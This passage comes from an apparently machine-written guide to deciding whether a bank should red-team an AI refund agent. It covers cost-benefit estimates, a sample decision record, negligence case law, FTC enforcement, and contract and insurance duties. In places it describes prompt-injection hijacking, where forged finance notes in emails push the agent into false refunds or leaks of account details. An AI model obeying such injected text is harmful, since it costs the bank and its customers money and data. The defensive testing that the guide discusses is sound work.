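The bank should then ask the supplier which version it tested, whether the testers wrote new attacks, how many attempts they made and which tools the model could use. BaFin suggests involving the maker in the tests and getting evidence that they took place. Even good results from the supplier's tests would not cover the bank's own refund tool.

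Finally, the bank should try a cheaper test. An engineer could spend a day sending the agent fake notes from finance, with its refund tool connected to a dummy account. If several of them work, the bank doesn't need to pay a red team to learn that the agent is easy to hijack. It should fix the problem first and save the red team for flaws that its own staff can't find.

### An estimate of what the test is worth

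All the figures in this example are invented. The bank thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has a serious flaw. A red team would cost €30,000 and have a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Repairing it would cost €20,000. Left unfixed, the flaw would cost an average of €250,000 over the year, for example if there were a 50% chance that criminals would discover it and the bank would lose €500,000 if they did.

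Loss averted: 0.30 × 0.60 × €250,000 = €45,000

Expected repairs: 0.30 × 0.60 × €20,000 = €3,600

Net benefit: €45,000 − €30,000 − €3,600 = €11,400

The test is worth buying on these figures. It breaks even if an unfixed flaw would cost about €187,000. If the flaw would cost only €25,000, the test would avert €4,500 and the bank should spend the money elsewhere. The bank's managers need only decide whether the loss would exceed the break-even point, so they can disagree about whether it would be €250,000 or €400,000 and still agree to buy the test.

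A clean result would be only moderately reassuring. Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 300 would have a serious flaw. The red team would find 180 of these and miss 120. Assuming it raises no false alarms, it would also give clean reports to the 700 sound agents. So 120 of the 820 agents with clean reports would be flawed, and a clean report would lower the bank's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 15%.

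The bank should also compare the red team with other ways to spend the money. Suppose an automated scan costs €3,000 and finds a quarter of serious flaws. Suppose also that having an employee approve every refund would cut the expected cost of a flaw from €250,000 to €25,000. At 100 refunds a day, one minute each and €40 an hour, the approvals would cost about €16,700 a year.

| Option | Cost, including expected repairs | Loss averted | Net benefit |
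|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | €33,600 | €45,000 | €11,400 |
| Automated scan | €4,500 | €18,750 | €14,250 |
| Employee approves each refund | €16,700 | €67,500 | €50,800 |

Approval is by far the best option because it limits the damage from flaws that no test would find. With approval in place, the red team is poor value because it would avert only €4,500 in losses.

A clean scan would lower the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 24%. If the red team could still find 60% of the remaining flaws, hiring it would bring a net benefit of about €3,600. But the flaws that a scan misses are probably harder to find. If the red team found only 50% of them, the bank would lose about €2,000 by hiring it.

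### Where the estimate misleads

The weakest figure is the 60%, because a red team doesn't know how many flaws it missed. The bank could get a rough idea by planting known flaws in a copy of the agent and counting how many the team finds.

The estimate is also easy to manipulate. A manager who wants to launch without a test only has to lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 30% to 20% for the red team to cost more than it is expected to save. Someone other than the product's owner should therefore choose the figures, preferably before seeing the price of the test.

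A guaranteed loss of €250,000 and a 1% chance of losing €25 million have the same expected cost, but losing €25 million could ruin a small bank. The bank should therefore consider the worst plausible loss separately from the expected cost and cap it if possible, for instance by stopping all refunds once the daily total passes a limit.

The benefit may not last a year either, because suppliers can change a rented model without announcing it, as BaFin warns. A spending limit in the payment software would still work after such a change, but a defence that relies on the wording of the agent's instructions might not.

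The most serious omission is harm to other people. If the agent leaks account details, criminals could use them to trick customers into sending money. Suppose a flaw would cost the bank €25,000 and its customers another €200,000. The bank would skip the test if it counted only its own loss, but the test is worth buying when customers' losses are included, because it averts €40,500 in expected losses. The bank should include those losses because customers did not choose the risk and can't commission a test.

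### A bad record and a good one

A bad record might read: "The model comes from a leading supplier that conducts extensive red teaming. The risk is low and no further testing is necessary." This record omits the model version and what the agent can do, and it relies on the supplier's tests of the model instead of tests of the bank's agent. It is also unsigned and doesn't include a date or event that would prompt the bank to review the decision.

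In the record below, the bank has decided to launch with an employee approving each refund.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 1.0 on the supplier's November 2026 model. It reads emails and the sender's own account, and proposes refunds of up to €200. It cannot pay. |
| Possible attackers | Anyone who can send an email or attachment |
| Rules checked | Not high-risk under the AI Act. Not a critical or important function under DORA (assessment F-12). No contract names a test. |
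| Supplier's evidence | Hijacking tests of the model without our tools. We give them little weight. |
| Our tests | 300 stock attacks and 50 of our own produced no false refund proposal. Staff rejected 48 of 50 false proposals that we planted. |
| Estimate | 30% chance of a serious flaw, costing €25,000 including customers' losses. A red team would avert about €4,500. Even at a 60% chance, it would avert only €9,000 and cost €30,000. |
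| Decision | No outside red team for this version |
| Disagreement | The head of security wanted a five-day exercise. Her reasons are attached. |
| Approved by | Head of payments, 4 December 2026 |
| Expires | 4 June 2027 |

The planted proposals matter because the whole decision depends on the employees reading what they approve. If they approved everything unread, the expected cost would be close to €250,000 again. The FMA expects test records to include the plan and scope, detailed results and proof that the firm has fixed the weaknesses, so the bank should keep those with the decision. A bank certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could refer to the decision in its Statement of Applicability.

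The FMA also expects new tests after larger changes, incidents and upgrades. For this agent, any of these events should reopen the decision:

- Somebody proposes to remove the employee's approval or raise the €200 limit.
- The supplier changes the model, or a weekly repeat of the 50 attacks suddenly gives different results.
- The agent gets a new tool or access to more data.
- Staff miss more than five of 50 planted proposals.
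- Criminals hijack a similar agent at another company.
- A new rule, contract or insurance policy calls for a particular test.

### How a court might judge the decision

In negligence cases, courts generally decide whether someone took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The bank's estimate has almost the same form. But Hand's loss includes harm to other people, so an estimate that leaves out harm to customers would be a poor defence.

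Following industry custom helps in defending against a negligence claim but may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. European courts apply their own national laws, but the German civil code similarly defines negligence by the care required, which may exceed what is customary. A bank that skipped a cheap and effective test could not rely on the fact that its competitors skipped it too.

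A customer's lawyer could also point to NIST's suggestion to red team for prompt injection, or to BaFin's case study. The bank could answer that both let the organisation decide whether to red team, but it would then have to show that it made that decision.

The customer would also have to show that the missing test would have found the flaw. An English court decides such questions on the balance of probabilities. A test that finds 60% of flaws would probably have found this one, but a test that finds only 40% probably would not have.

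In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong refund information its chatbot gave a passenger, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The case involved an honest customer and a mistaken answer, so the tribunal did not decide how much testing against attackers is reasonable.

### What the FTC has treated as unreasonable

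The US Federal Trade Commission has no authority over banks, but its approach matters to many of their suppliers and would apply to an American retailer with the same agent. The Commission can act against both unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits don't outweigh that injury.

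The FTC has mostly defined reasonable security case by case. Cohen (2014), in *The Law of Securing Data on Networked Computers*, noted that the agency had issued no regulations listing the practices it considered reasonable under its general power. A separate rule now requires non-bank financial companies to have yearly penetration tests unless they monitor their systems continuously, with an exemption for small firms.

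The FTC has cited missing security tests in several complaints. The clearest example is LightYear, which sold software to car dealers. A hacker accessed unencrypted data on about 12.5 million consumers. According to Manatt's *Tech Company Settles Data Security Action With FTC*, the FTC alleged that LightYear had done no vulnerability scanning, penetration testing or anything else that would have detected the weakness, although cheap measures were readily available. LightYear agreed to set up a full security programme.

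The FTC's case against ClixSense, a website that paid people to take surveys, rested partly on the company's claim to use "the latest security and encryption techniques". JD Supra's *Twenty Years Under the Microscope* lists vulnerability and penetration testing first among its examples of what the FTC said the company had failed to do.

A company that runs security tests may also need to configure them properly and fix the flaws it learns about. WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC issues complaint and proposed settlement with online retailer* (2022) reports that the FTC accused CafePress, an online retailer of customised goods, of failing to configure its vulnerability and penetration testing properly and to follow its own written security policies. Appel (2025) reports that a vendor allegedly told Illuminate Education about big security flaws in January 2020 and that the company did not fix them. A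 hacker later reached the data of 10.1 million students, according to the FTC. A red-team report that nobody acts on could therefore leave a company worse off than having no report, because it proves that the company knew about the flaws.

These cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the missing tests alone broke the law. The companies also had other failings, such as poor password protection at CafePress. In another case, the FTC (2016) found that the security of LabMD, a medical laboratory, lacked "even basic precautions". An appeals court threw out the FTC's order because the order required the company to meet a standard of reasonableness without specifying what to do (*LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, 2018). The court also observed that the complaint listed measures LabMD had failed to perform instead of specific acts.

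State officials can set more specific security requirements than the FTC. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* contrasts the FTC's general demand for a security programme with settlements in New York, California and Connecticut. The states obtained $5.1 million in penalties and required particular controls, and at least one settlement explicitly required penetration testing.

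None of these cases concerned an AI system. The closest AI case is probably the FTC's 2023 action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, which is different from testing its resistance to attack. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition this way for five years.

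### The 2026 inquiries

An AI security case may be coming. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC wants marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. It also plans to send demands to other AI organisations and make executives testify.

States are using existing laws too. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws in the Hugging Face incident, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama and California have since issued subpoenas.

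These inquiries are an awkward precedent for a company deciding whether to test, because OpenAI and Anthropic did test their models and the incidents happened during testing. Any resulting case may therefore concern how they contained their tests, or what they told the public, more than whether they tested enough. The request for marketing materials is still a useful warning for the bank. If its website calls the agent "rigorously tested", the decision record should show rigorous tests.

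### Contracts and insurance

A contract can decide the question before a court or regulator does. If a business customer's contract requires "annual independent penetration testing of all AI systems", the bank's estimate no longer matters, and a recorded decision not to test would document a breach. The bank should check its contracts before making its estimate. It should also ask for contract wording that explicitly covers malicious emails to the agent.

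The bank is also a customer of technology suppliers, and DORA allows financial firms to contract only with suppliers that meet appropriate security standards. Firms must also be able to end a contract if evidence shows weaknesses in how the supplier manages technology risk. These rules give the bank a good reason to ask for test results before signing, while the supplier is still trying to win the contract.

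Insurers often ask about security on the application form, and a company can lose its cover over a wrong answer. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy because the policyholder, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. If the form asks whether the bank tests its AI systems against attack, the person filling it in should read the decision record first. For this agent, the accurate answer would be that staff tried 350 attacks and that no outside team has tested it.
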